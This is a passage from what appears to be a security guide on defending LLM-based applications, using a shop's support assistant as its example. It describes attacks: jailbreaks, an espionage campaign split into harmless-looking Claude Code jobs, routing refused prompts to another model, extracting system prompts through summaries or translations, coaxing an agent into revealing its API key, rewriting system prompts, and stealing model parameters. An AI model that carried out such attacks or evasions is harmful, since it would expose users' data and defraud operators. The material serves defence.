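An automated check can approve routine actions without tiring human reviewers, but attackers can get past it, as the attack on Claude Code's auto mode showed. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) supports running unattended coding agents in a sandbox.

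A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The sandbox should contain no passwords or keys that the task doesn't need, and it should block network connections except to approved addresses. Sandboxes can have flaws. The documentation for OpenClaw, an AI agent, describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary", according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*.

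Sandboxing helps the shop most where software opens customers' attachments or runs model-written code. It does less to control the email tool, which has to work from inside the sandbox. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, if a sandbox permits outgoing email, a hijacked agent can still leak data in a plausible message. The email tool therefore needs a separate check on what it sends and to whom.

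### The redesigned assistant

The shop can split its assistant in two. At night, a model with no tools reads each email separately and returns one category from a fixed list. The application's code then sends a prewritten answer to general questions and a prewritten request to log in to questions about an order. Complaints and anything unclear wait until morning, when another model call looks up the order and drafts a response. Once a member of staff approves the draft, the code sends it only to the address on the customer's account, so the man who wrote in cannot receive the kettle customer's details even if the staff member approves the draft carelessly.

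The assistant keeps its three tools in the chat, but code limits each one. It can look up only the logged-in customer's orders and refund only an order that passes the ownership, delivery and £50 checks. Emails, including copies of conversations, go only to the address on the account. The web page displays replies as plain text, adds links only from the shop's own list and removes any other web address.

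| What an attacker wants | Why the assistant can no longer do it |
|---|---|
| Get a customer's order history by emailing the shop | The overnight model has no tools, and order details go only to the account's address |
| Trigger refunds by email | The refund tool works only in a logged-in chat |
| See another customer's orders in the chat | The lookup tool searches only the logged-in customer's orders |
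| Send phishing emails from the shop's address | Code fixes the recipient in the chat and the wording at night |
| Leak an address through an image link | The page doesn't load images from replies |
| Send customers to a fake returns site | The page shows only the shop's own links |

The shop gives up some convenience. Customers who email at night about an order have to log in or wait, and the assistant can no longer send a copy of a chat to a customer's partner. An altered help page could still make the assistant give a false answer. A customer can also still claim that an intact kettle arrived cracked and get £32 back, because the shop wants the assistant to refund customers who report damage.

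## Detecting and limiting abuse of permitted functions

A customer's false claim about a cracked kettle passes every check in the shop's refund tool. Defences against prompt injection don't help either, because the customer hasn't injected any instructions. He has used one of the shop's functions for his own ends. Vassilev and colleagues (2024) called this an abuse violation.

A request may be harmful only because of its purpose, as when a customer falsely claims that a kettle arrived cracked. Scale matters too. One report of a cracked kettle is unremarkable, but twelve from accounts that share a delivery address are probably fraud. Requests that are harmless individually can also be harmful together. A customer might ask which parcels need no signature, then how long the shop waits before it replaces a lost one, and a week later report a parcel lost. Honest customers ask these things too,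 so a filter that checks one message at a time will miss the pattern.

### Asking, jailbreaking and borrowing a good name

Many abusers ask directly for what they want. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages with fewer signs of a non-native writer. Honest people often want the same help, and the request may not reveal that the recipient is a victim.

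A jailbreak is easier to spot because the attacker has to work around a restriction. Providers also add classifiers that run separately from the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it diverted sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone known as Pliny the Liberator soon claimed to have broken the restrictions and posted answers on explosives and other subjects. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only got the model to stop refusing, which does not disable the classifiers. It added that some answers came from other models and the rest contained only public information. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the distinction matters to anyone testing one, because overcoming a model's refusals defeats only one of the two layers.

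An attacker can also use a trusted service to attack other people. Some chatbots let users publish a conversation as a page on the provider's website. An attacker could have the model write an installation guide, steer it into including a command that downloads malware, publish the page and advertise it to people searching for the software. Because the web address is familiar, readers may trust the page and link filters may let it through. The provider can scan pages when users publish them, label them as user-created and remove them quickly after a complaint. The shop had a similar weakness when its assistant would email a chat transcript to any address.

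### An espionage campaign made of routine tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' systems. It attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. The group aimed at roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

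A human operator chose each target. The group's software then divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also posed as employees of security firms testing a client's defences. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

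Anthropic permits security testing, and professionals do these same jobs on systems whose owners have hired them. Its safeguards did not detect that the operators' story was false, or link the jobs early enough to prevent the intrusions. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign, which at its peak made thousands of requests at several per second, faster than anyone could make them by hand.

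Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks. It estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. That figure could be too high, since Anthropic sees only activity on Claude and the group may have done other work elsewhere. Claude hindered the attackers by reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as discoveries, but defenders shouldn't count on such mistakes continuing as models improve.

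### Grok's image editing

Abusing Grok took far less ingenuity. Users of the social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter a photo, and Grok's account would post the result publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and many users began asking the chatbot to undress women and children in photos. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from then until 8 January, more than 14 times the 311,762 in the nine days before.

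That count includes harmless pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated how many were sexualised by examining a random 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports the nonprofit's estimate of 3 million sexualised images, about 23,000 of them showing children. The figure for children implies about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could move that estimate by about 20% either way. Errors in judging age could move it further, but the scale is not in doubt.

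Users didn't need a jailbreak, because Grok's image function did what they asked and then published the result. A daily count of images would have revealed the surge. On 14 January, two weeks after Musk's post, X announced restrictions on undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). According to the OECD's incident entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), the restrictions came only after widespread harm and public outcry. Even then, the standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed people, according to Engadget. A company that offers one function through several products should put the limit in the function's own code, so that it applies in all of them.

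### What the providers' threat reports add

In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI reports that it has disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. In its February 2026 report of the same title, OpenAI warns that abuse seldom stays on one platform and describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's model. In late 2025, Google still considered AI attack tools experimental and not very successful, according to the *November cyber roundup* (2025) from ICAEW, an accountancy body.

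That assessment is now out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026 in which criminals and lone activists ran campaigns that would once have needed a skilled team. Four of its less dramatic cases show how ordinary the requests can be.

| Operation | What the users asked for | What they obtained | What Anthropic did |
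|---|---|---|---|
| Spying on Iranians | Small web-development jobs, through 16 free organisation accounts | Fake login pages and malware | Banned the accounts |
| Buying goods for Russian defence customers | Price enquiries, tender documents, supplier searches | A route around European export controls | Banned the account and watched for new ones |
| Selling political influence | Original and rewritten news articles | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | Removed the account before the sites had built an audience |
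| Serving virologists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude | Help with grant applications and research papers | Editing help, though a classifier blocked work on making a virus more dangerous | Banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days |

In the Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards were less consistent when the user broke the same work into harmless-looking pieces over several sessions. A high refusal rate on obvious requests is therefore weak evidence of how well a service handles abuse that is split up this way.

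The virology platform's operator built software that took prompts Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's more permissive model. One provider's refusal can move the abuse elsewhere without ending it, so providers have reason to share what they find.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, and a provider can only report abuse that it detects. The reports are good evidence of how people abuse these services, but not of how common abuse is or what share of it providers catch. The same limit applies to Anthropic's (2026) separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

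### Attackers beyond a provider's reach

In November 2026, the UK's NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks using autonomous AI tools. Security professionals use such tools to test their own defences, but attackers had used them to break into some systems and disrupt others. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* notes that two of the tools, Artex and Cairn, are free to download. They find systems exposed to the internet and quickly try weak passwords. The NCSC found no new kinds of vulnerability behind the rise.

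The attackers combined these tools with cheap open models or bought access from illicit resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026). When an attacker runs an open model on his own computer, no provider can refuse his requests, review his account or ban him. The shop therefore has to secure its own systems, whatever model providers do. According to the NCSC's annual report, covered in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026), 88% of incidents at large organisations began with phishing, misused accounts, or attacks on public-facing applications or remote services.

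### Rules, identity and limits on functions

Usage rules stop few abusers by themselves, but they give a company grounds to refuse a request or close an account. The shop's rules could forbid customers from making false claims, using multiple accounts to collect refunds, or using the assistant for anything except support. Precise rules also help staff treat similar cases alike.

Identity checks make each extra account harder to open, but they are far from conclusive. Abusers in Anthropic's cases used foreign phone numbers, rotated accounts and hid their locations. One criminal group sent victims to a copy of an identity-checking site that relayed the genuine check, then took over the session the victim had just verified. Checks also burden honest users and leave the company with documents to protect. The shop doesn't need to collect passports, because it already holds delivery addresses and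 can ask its payment company whether two accounts use the same card.

Operators who limit functions don't have to guess users' intentions. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic permits searches for vulnerabilities in source code but blocks them in compiled programs, where attackers use such searches more often. A shop could pay the first damage claim at once, ask for a photo with the second and send the third to a member of staff. A fraudster could fake the photo but couldn't use one account to collect dozens of refunds overnight.

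Such limits also obstruct some legitimate work. For example, a security analyst may need to examine an old program whose source code no longer exists. Trusted access lets a provider relax a limit for professionals after checking who they are and what they intend to do. It would have required the espionage group to prove its cover story instead of just stating it. The provider still has to monitor these accounts, because their extra access makes them a target for theft. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes.

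### Why most alarms are false

Like the classifier on the shop's inbox, one that looks for abuse raises mostly false alarms, and on a large service they number in the thousands. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its classifier catches 95% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 950 abusive conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, 10,940 in all, so only 8.7% of the flags are correct. In general,

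share of flags that are correct = r × c / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of conversations that are abusive, c the share of abusive conversations the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. Raising c from 95% to 99% barely helps, lifting the share to 9.0%. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% lifts it to 49%.

A second stage can examine only the flagged conversations, using evidence too slow or intrusive to gather for everyone. Suppose an automated review of each account's recent activity keeps the flag on 90% of the abusive conversations that reach it and 2% of the harmless ones.

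| Stage | Abusive | Harmless | Share abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| After the classifier | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| After the second stage | 855 | 200 | 81% |

At five minutes per conversation, staff would need about 912 hours to read everything the classifier flagged, but only 88 hours to read what remains after the second stage. However, the second stage also increases the number of abusive conversations the service misses from 50 to 145.

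The gain depends on the second stage making different mistakes from the first. A similar classifier reading the same text would probably misjudge many of the same conversations. If it kept the flags on 20% of the harmless conversations instead of 2%, only 30% of the remaining flags would be correct.

The response to a flag should match the strength of the evidence. Blocking everyone flagged in the first stage would turn away more than ten innocent users for each abuser. Switching a flagged request to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, does less harm than blocking when the flag is wrong. The shop could ask for a photo after a weak signal and suspend an account only after a person has reviewed it.

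Sometimes even a person who can read the whole conversation can't tell whether a request is abuse. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. A stricter filter would have blocked this application along with legitimate work on vaccines.

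### Reviewing accounts and protecting privacy

Repeated abuse is easier to detect across an account than in a single conversation. Suppose the million conversations come from 50,000 accounts with 20 each, and 50 of those accounts commit all the abuse. An abusive account would have about 19 flagged conversations, while an ordinary one would usually have none. If the service reviewed every account with at least four flags, it would find practically all 50 abusers and only about two innocent users.

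Real results would be worse, because false alarms aren't spread randomly across users. A crime novelist or a security tester might set off the classifier every day. Abusers can also spread their work across accounts. If each of the 1,000 abusive conversations came from a different account, no abusive account would reach four flags. The service would first have to link the accounts, for example through shared payment cards, network addresses or unusual wording.

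A model provider can sometimes act before anyone else knows of an operation. Anthropic points out that a social media company usually encounters an influence campaign once posts are circulating, whereas a model provider may notice it while the operators are still planning and writing. After publication, Anthropic has to rely on other companies and researchers to learn what happened.

All this requires someone to store and examine private conversations, most of them innocent. In the worked example, staff would read 200 harmless conversations that both stages had flagged. Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their conversations, and the virology platform used such a service to hide what its users were doing. Refusing to offer it would expose hospitals' and law firms' data to catch a few abusers. A provider can instead run classifiers as requests arrive and keep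 only the flags, though reviewers would then have less evidence when a user disputes a decision.

The shop can avoid much of this conflict. To find refund fraud, it can count claims per delivery address and payment card without reading any chats. Staff need to open a conversation only when those counts look suspicious. The shop can also delete old conversations on a fixed schedule.

### Suspending accounts and holding back models

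Suspension stops an abuser who can't easily open another account. It only delays the others, such as the virology operator, who returned within days. The shop should suspend linked accounts together, since closing one at a time would let the fraudster work out which signals gave him away. It should also freeze pending refunds and let customers appeal to a person, because honest neighbours or flatmates can share an address.

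A provider that doubts its filters can also delay the product. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models until its misuse classifiers improve. At the same time, the company announced a separate six-week delay in training its next model. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

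Models already on sale stay available, including Claude Fable 5.2, which came out three weeks before the announcement. The Tech Trenches commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. Anthropic could answer that objection by publishing the catch rate and false-alarm rate at which it would end the pause, along with results from outside testers.

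## Protecting the API against stolen keys, runaway costs and broken access checks

Suspending abusive customers doesn't stop a thief who has copied the shop's key to the model provider's API. The thief sends requests straight to the provider, so none of the shop's checks apply, and the provider bills the shop. The shop also needs to protect its own API. If even one endpoint (an address where the API accepts one kind of request) lacks a login check, strangers can get other people's conversations.

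Most of these faults existed before language models. Singh and colleagues match the risks on OWASP's 2025 list to standard categories of software weakness. They pair excessive agency with missing login and permission checks, and unbounded consumption with software that lets users exhaust its resources. Misinformation is the only risk without a matching category. The usual fixes work for stolen keys and missing checks, but not for prompt injection, even though the researchers pair it with SQL injection.

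The consequences are larger in a generative AI application, because thieves can easily resell access to a model and chat records can hold years of candid conversation. Some problems are also new. The cost of a request depends heavily on its length, so capping the number of requests does little to limit spending. Anyone who can edit the system prompt can change how the assistant treats every user, even though the prompt may sit in a database looking like any other text. An attacker may also get a key by asking an agent for it.

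### How keys leak

An API key is a long string of characters, and a provider will usually accept requests from anyone who has it. Developers often leak keys by leaving them in code they publish. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Public code changes on GitHub grew by about 43% over the same period, so the number of leaked AI secrets per change rose by roughly 27%. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that the company's previous count depended on what the detectors covered and how they treated duplicates, and that some of the keys may no longer have worked. The same caution applies to the new figure.

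*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) did test whether keys worked. It searched the finished pages of about 10 million websites and found 1,748 valid keys across 14 services. Of the 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys, 181 were valid. About 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript, the code a page runs in the visitor's browser. Of these, 62% appeared only in files that build tools had assembled for the live site, so scanning the developers' source code would have missed them.

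The shop would make this mistake if its chat page called the model provider directly, because the page would have to send the key to every visitor's browser. A phone app that did the same would have the same problem, since anyone could download it and extract the key.

Demir and colleagues then emailed the sites' owners. Within two weeks the number of exposures had halved, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%. Many owners had taken the key off the page without revoking it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

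A key can also become dangerous after a developer publishes it. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* reports that Truffle Security found 2,863 public Google keys that could be used to send requests to Gemini. Many were originally used to identify a project in services such as Google Maps, where developers could reasonably leave them visible. When someone later added Gemini to the project, the same key also gave access to the model.

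METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had an API key stolen through an agent. According to MSSP Alert's *AI safety organization METR reports API key theft and credit misuse*, a researcher had put the agent on a public server behind a Google login, but the login check failed open, letting in visitors it should have blocked. An attacker asked the agent for its key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR didn't notice, partly because its own experiments use huge numbers of tokens and often produce spurious errors.

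### Model servers left open

A company that runs a model on its own server has no provider key to lose, but it may leave the server open to everyone. Ollama, a popular program for running models, has no built-in login. Its standard installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but following the usual instructions for its Docker version, a ready-made package for servers, exposes it to the network. Unless a firewall blocks the connection, anyone on the internet may be able to use the model.

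Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet for open Ollama servers almost every day for a year. They found 10,473 on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last. Scans found 152,137 addresses at least once, but some servers may be counted several times because a server's address can change. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, while a tenth appeared on at least 90. Owners rarely fixed known flaws. For each of five flaws studied, at most 2.9% of the addresses running affected versions had upgraded by the end of the study.

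Many of these servers offered little worth stealing. By January 2026, about 6,400 of them had SmolLM2 135M each day, a model small enough to run on a cheap computer. But Ollama's API lets a stranger download other models onto the server or delete the owner's, so a powerful machine is worth taking over regardless of which model it currently offers.

Attackers find open servers quickly. Pillar Security's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Attempts began within hours of an endpoint appearing in public search engines for internet-connected devices.

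### The trade in stolen access

The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for gaining illegal access to a language model, usually with stolen credentials. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes an early case in which attackers broke into a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and stole its cloud credentials. They then targeted ten cloud-hosted model services, intending to sell the access while the account's owner paid. According to CyberInsider, Sysdig had seen model requests from such attacks increase tenfold by July 2024.

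Resellers usually place a proxy, a server that passes on requests, between their customers and the stolen keys. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes one proxy with 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone. Spreading requests over many keys keeps each victim's bill low enough to escape notice. For example, $1,100 of usage in a day, split evenly across those 55 keys, would add only $20 in charges to each.

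In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over the activities of one such group, which it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft says the group's members collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI services, altered those services and resold access, including to people who made sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on, and after the seizure some members turned on one another. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four alleged developers of the group's tools, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

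The wider trade in stolen access kept growing. In November 2026, Google reported that some criminals now specialise in breaking into companies while others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and resell it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes one called Jet Night, which offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of its suppliers used a victim's keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or over 1,000 a minute, at a cost of nearly $1 million. The supplier evidently didn't care about being noticed, because a victim who spots the theft the next morning already owes the money.

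### Why request limits don't limit the bill

Many web services protect themselves by limiting how many requests each user can make per minute. That works well when requests cost roughly the same, but model providers bill by the token. Suppose the shop's provider charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The cost of a request in dollars is then

cost = (5 × input tokens + 25 × output tokens) / 1,000,000

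A limit of 60 requests a minute allows 86,400 a day. The table shows what these could cost.

| Request | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of one | Cost of 86,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 2,000 | 300 | $0.0175 | $1,512 |
| Very long request | 100,000 | 8,000 | $0.70 | $60,480 |

An attacker who pastes in a long document and asks for a long answer can cost the shop 40 times as much without exceeding the request limit. Request limits still help slow down password guessing and attempts to copy a model through thousands of queries, but the shop also has to limit tokens and spending.

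The application can start by limiting the size of each request. If genuine requests never need more than 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, it can reject longer inputs and have the provider stop answers at 500 tokens. The most expensive request then costs $0.0425, and 86,400 of them cost $3,672. That is still far too much for one customer, so each customer also needs a daily budget. A daily budget of 50 cents would pay for 28 ordinary requests.

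A fraudster with 1,000 accounts could still spend $500 a day, so the shop also needs a cap on total spending. If it normally spends $35 a day on 2,000 requests, it might send an alert at $70 and shut off the assistant at $150. An attacker who reaches the cap would shut down the assistant for everyone, but the customer budgets make this harder, since it would take 300 accounts to spend $150. The shop should also give the chat and the overnight inbox separate caps, and show customers a contact form when the chat reaches its limit.

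The application has to check these budgets before it calls the model, when the length of the answer is still unknown. It can reserve the most the request could cost and return the unused part once the answer is complete. If it subtracted the cost only at that point, an attacker could send 100 requests at once, and all of them might pass the check before the first one reduced the budget.

### Limits on agent loops

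Because an agent sends the whole context again on every pass, its cost grows faster than the number of passes. If the first call has c input tokens, each pass adds a tokens, and the agent makes n passes, the total input is

n × c + a × n(n − 1) / 2

Suppose the kettle customer's request starts with 2,000 tokens, each pass adds 1,000, and the model writes 300 tokens per pass. Her four passes use 14,000 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens, and cost $0.10. If a confusing tool result made the agent run for 50 passes, the input would grow to 1,325,000 tokens and the cost to $7.00. The request would cost 70 times as much for 12.5 times as many passes. Some providers charge less for input they have recently processed, which would reduce the difference but not remove it.

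The shop's own API would count all 50 passes as one request, so the application should limit the passes for each message. A limit of eight would allow twice as many as the kettle refund needs and keep the cost to at most $0.28 on the same assumptions. The application should also stop the agent if it repeats a tool call with the same inputs, because another identical result is unlikely to help.

### Why the provider needs a cap as well

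Budgets set in the shop's application don't limit what a thief can spend by calling the provider directly with the shop's key. Only a limit at the provider can do that. An alert is a poor substitute because the charges continue until someone acts on it. In February 2026, someone used a Google key stolen from a three-person startup in Mexico to run up $82,314 in charges over two days. The startup normally spent $180 a month. At an even rate, the charges came to about $1,715 an hour, so if an alert had arrived at midnight and nobody had read it until eight, the thief would have run up almost $14,000 in the meantime.

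Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that some Google customers could limit the number of requests and others could set budget alerts. The startup's developer wanted a spending cap for each API and an automatic freeze when usage became wildly abnormal. The shop should check whether its provider stops serving requests at the limit or only sends an email. A prepaid balance without automatic top-ups caps spending if the provider stops serving requests when the balance runs out.

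### How an agent got into McKinsey's assistant

Staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use Lilli, an internal AI assistant, to search the firm's research and discuss client work. On 28 February 2026, an autonomous agent built by the security startup CodeWall attacked Lilli without a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* gives the fullest account.

The agent first found public documentation for Lilli's API, which listed more than 200 endpoints. Of these, 22 accepted requests without a login, including one that saved users' searches in a database. Its developers had protected the search terms with parameterised queries, but the code pasted the field names in each request (the labels that identify each piece of data) directly into the SQL command. Parameterised queries can protect values but not column names, so the code should have accepted only names from a fixed list.

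The database's error messages repeated the field names the agent had sent. The agent used these errors to work out the structure of the command and, after 15 attempts, began receiving live data. It then exploited a missing ownership check to read individual employees' search histories. The attack took two hours and cost $20 in tokens, according to The Stack. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the publication that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

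CodeWall says the agent could read and change the entire live database, including 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and a list of 728,000 files. CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March and says McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day.

McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability in a statement on 11 March and said it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement doesn't mention CodeWall's figures. A person close to McKinsey said the files themselves were in separate storage and "never at risk", according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

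These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CodeWall mostly counts what its agent could reach, while McKinsey describes what it has evidence of someone reading. Still, consultants used Lilli to discuss clients, so 46.5 million readable messages would almost certainly have included client information. CodeWall sells this kind of testing and gains from a dramatic story. McKinsey's statement confirms that the flaw was real, but outsiders can't check how far the agent got because CodeWall hasn't published the exact requests it sent, as D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*.

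### Why write access to system prompts matters

The same database contained Lilli's system prompts. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with a single request, although it doesn't claim to have changed any.

Rewriting a system prompt gives an attacker more power than prompt injection, because it replaces the developer's instructions for every user at once. With prompt injection, such as through a planted email, the model still has the developer's instructions and may follow them instead, and the attack usually affects only one conversation.

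At the shop, the refund function would still enforce the £50 limit, but the assistant could tell every customer who asks about a refund to phone a fraudster's number. The web page would remove an unapproved web address from the reply, but not a phone number.

Many databases can record every change to a prompt if their owners turn the feature on, so CodeWall's warning that a changed prompt leaves no log trail isn't always true. The shop can also keep its prompts with the application's code, so that changing one requires a colleague's review and a new release. If it must store them in a database, the live application's account should be able to read them but not edit them.

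### Exposed chat records

Strangers can sometimes read conversations without attacking the API. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes unprotected databases of logged AI interactions, including audio, that a researcher named Fowler discovered. Public access ended soon after Fowler reported them, but criminals could have used the contents for phishing, identity theft or cloning people's voices. A company that logs every interaction for training or quality checks creates another copy of its customers' conversations, which needs the same access checks as the original. The company can reduce the risk by not recording what it doesn't need.

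### Controls, in order

The shop should start with authentication, because it can't decide what callers may see until it knows who they are. Every endpoint should require a valid login unless the developers deliberately made it public. If the login service breaks, the endpoint should reject every request, which METR's server failed to do. The shop can test this by listing every endpoint in its code and calling each one without logging in. The same test would have revealed the 22 open endpoints on Lilli. If the shop runs its own model server, a firewall should block outside connections, and requests should pass through software that checks logins.

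The order-lookup tool already checks that an order belongs to the customer asking, and the endpoints that return old conversations or photos of damaged goods need the same check. Long random record numbers are hard to guess, but they don't protect a record once its number leaks.

Keys should stay on the shop's servers, never in a web page or an app. The chat, the inbox and the developers' tests should have separate keys, each limited to the model it needs. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Dan Moore of FusionAuth recommends replacing permanent keys with credentials that expire soon after use begins. A thief who copies a one-hour credential can use it for at most an hour, provided it can't create others. If a tool needs a key, ordinary code should add it after the model has chosen the tool, so that a hijacked agent has no key to reveal.

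The application should also keep each customer's data separate wherever it stores or reuses it. If the shop saves money by storing answers to common questions but looks them up only by the question's wording, the second customer to ask "Where is my order?" could receive the first customer's delivery details. Answers that use personal data should be stored under the customer's account or not at all. A software company that runs assistants for several shops should keep each shop's documents in a separate search index.

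The shop spends a steady $35 a day, so unusual spending is much easier to notice than it was at METR. Spending alerts can still miss a stolen key, because Help Net Security reports that one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alarms. The shop should therefore also set alerts for use from an unfamiliar network, calls to a model it never uses and the creation of new keys.

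Finally, the shop should practise revoking its keys before it has to. Staff can issue a second key, switch the application to it, revoke the first, and confirm that the provider rejects the old key while the assistant still works. They should time the exercise, because at the rate of the Jet Night supplier's attack, every ten minutes of delay would cost about $20,000.

Revoking the stolen key may not be enough if the thief also got into the cloud account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that one group tried to create more keys in its victims' accounts, and that another attacker kept creating and deleting accounts to get around rate limits. So the shop has to remove every key and account it doesn't recognise. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims revoked their keys, so revoking keys quickly also seems to disrupt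 resellers.

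## Limiting what attackers can extract through ordinary queries

A customer with a valid login, a small budget and access only to her own orders can still use queries to extract hidden parts of the context, details of the model, and text the model memorised in training. The shop controls what goes into the context. The provider has to protect the model and its training data, but its defences also affect honest customers such as the shop.

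### Hidden context

The customer sees only the chat, but the model also receives the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any retrieved help pages. She can ask for this text directly. If the model refuses, she can ask for a summary, a translation or one rule at a time. She can also infer rules from the assistant's behaviour. If it refunds £49 but not £51, she can tell that the limit is about £50.

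Telling the model to keep its system prompt secret doesn't prevent attackers from extracting it. The model has to use the prompt to generate its replies, and the request for secrecy is one more instruction that it may fail to follow. A filter on replies can catch an exact copy of the prompt but will probably miss a translation.

Invicti explains that OWASP treats hidden context exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. Tool descriptions show an attacker which functions are worth hijacking, and knowing the assistant's exact rules makes it easier to word an injection. The severity depends on what leaks. An instruction to be polite is useless to an attacker, but a database password may let them reach the database without going through the assistant.

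The shop must keep passwords, keys and other customers' data out of the context, along with any rule that works only while it is secret. For example, if the shop doesn't ask for a photo when a damage claim is below £20, that threshold belongs in the refund function's code, although a fraudster could still find it by making claims of different sizes. The same applies to retrieved text. If staff notes on spotting refund fraud are in the same search index as the help pages, a well-chosen question could bring the notes into the chat. The shop can check its design by asking what harm would follow if customers could read the entire context of their own conversations.

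The shop can't count on hiding which model it uses either. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) identifies the model behind a service by asking harmless questions about the service's own subject. It puts the same questions to known models, has them continue the service's answers and respond to follow-up questions, and picks the model whose text is most similar to the service's. With 27 candidate models and 18 system prompts, its first choice was correct 80.6% of the time. A filter for malicious requests is unlikely to flag such questions, because a question to the shop could simply be about choosing a kettle.

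### Recovering a model's parameters

An attacker who wants the model itself can try to recover its parameters, the numbers learned during training. Recovering all of them would reproduce the original model. The attacker can also try to train a different model to imitate the original's behaviour, which gives it similar abilities.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two commercial models through an ordinary API, although only in a scrambled form and not as the exact parameters. They targeted the last step of the calculation. By then, the model has condensed the context into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to give every token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The scores are

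z = W × h

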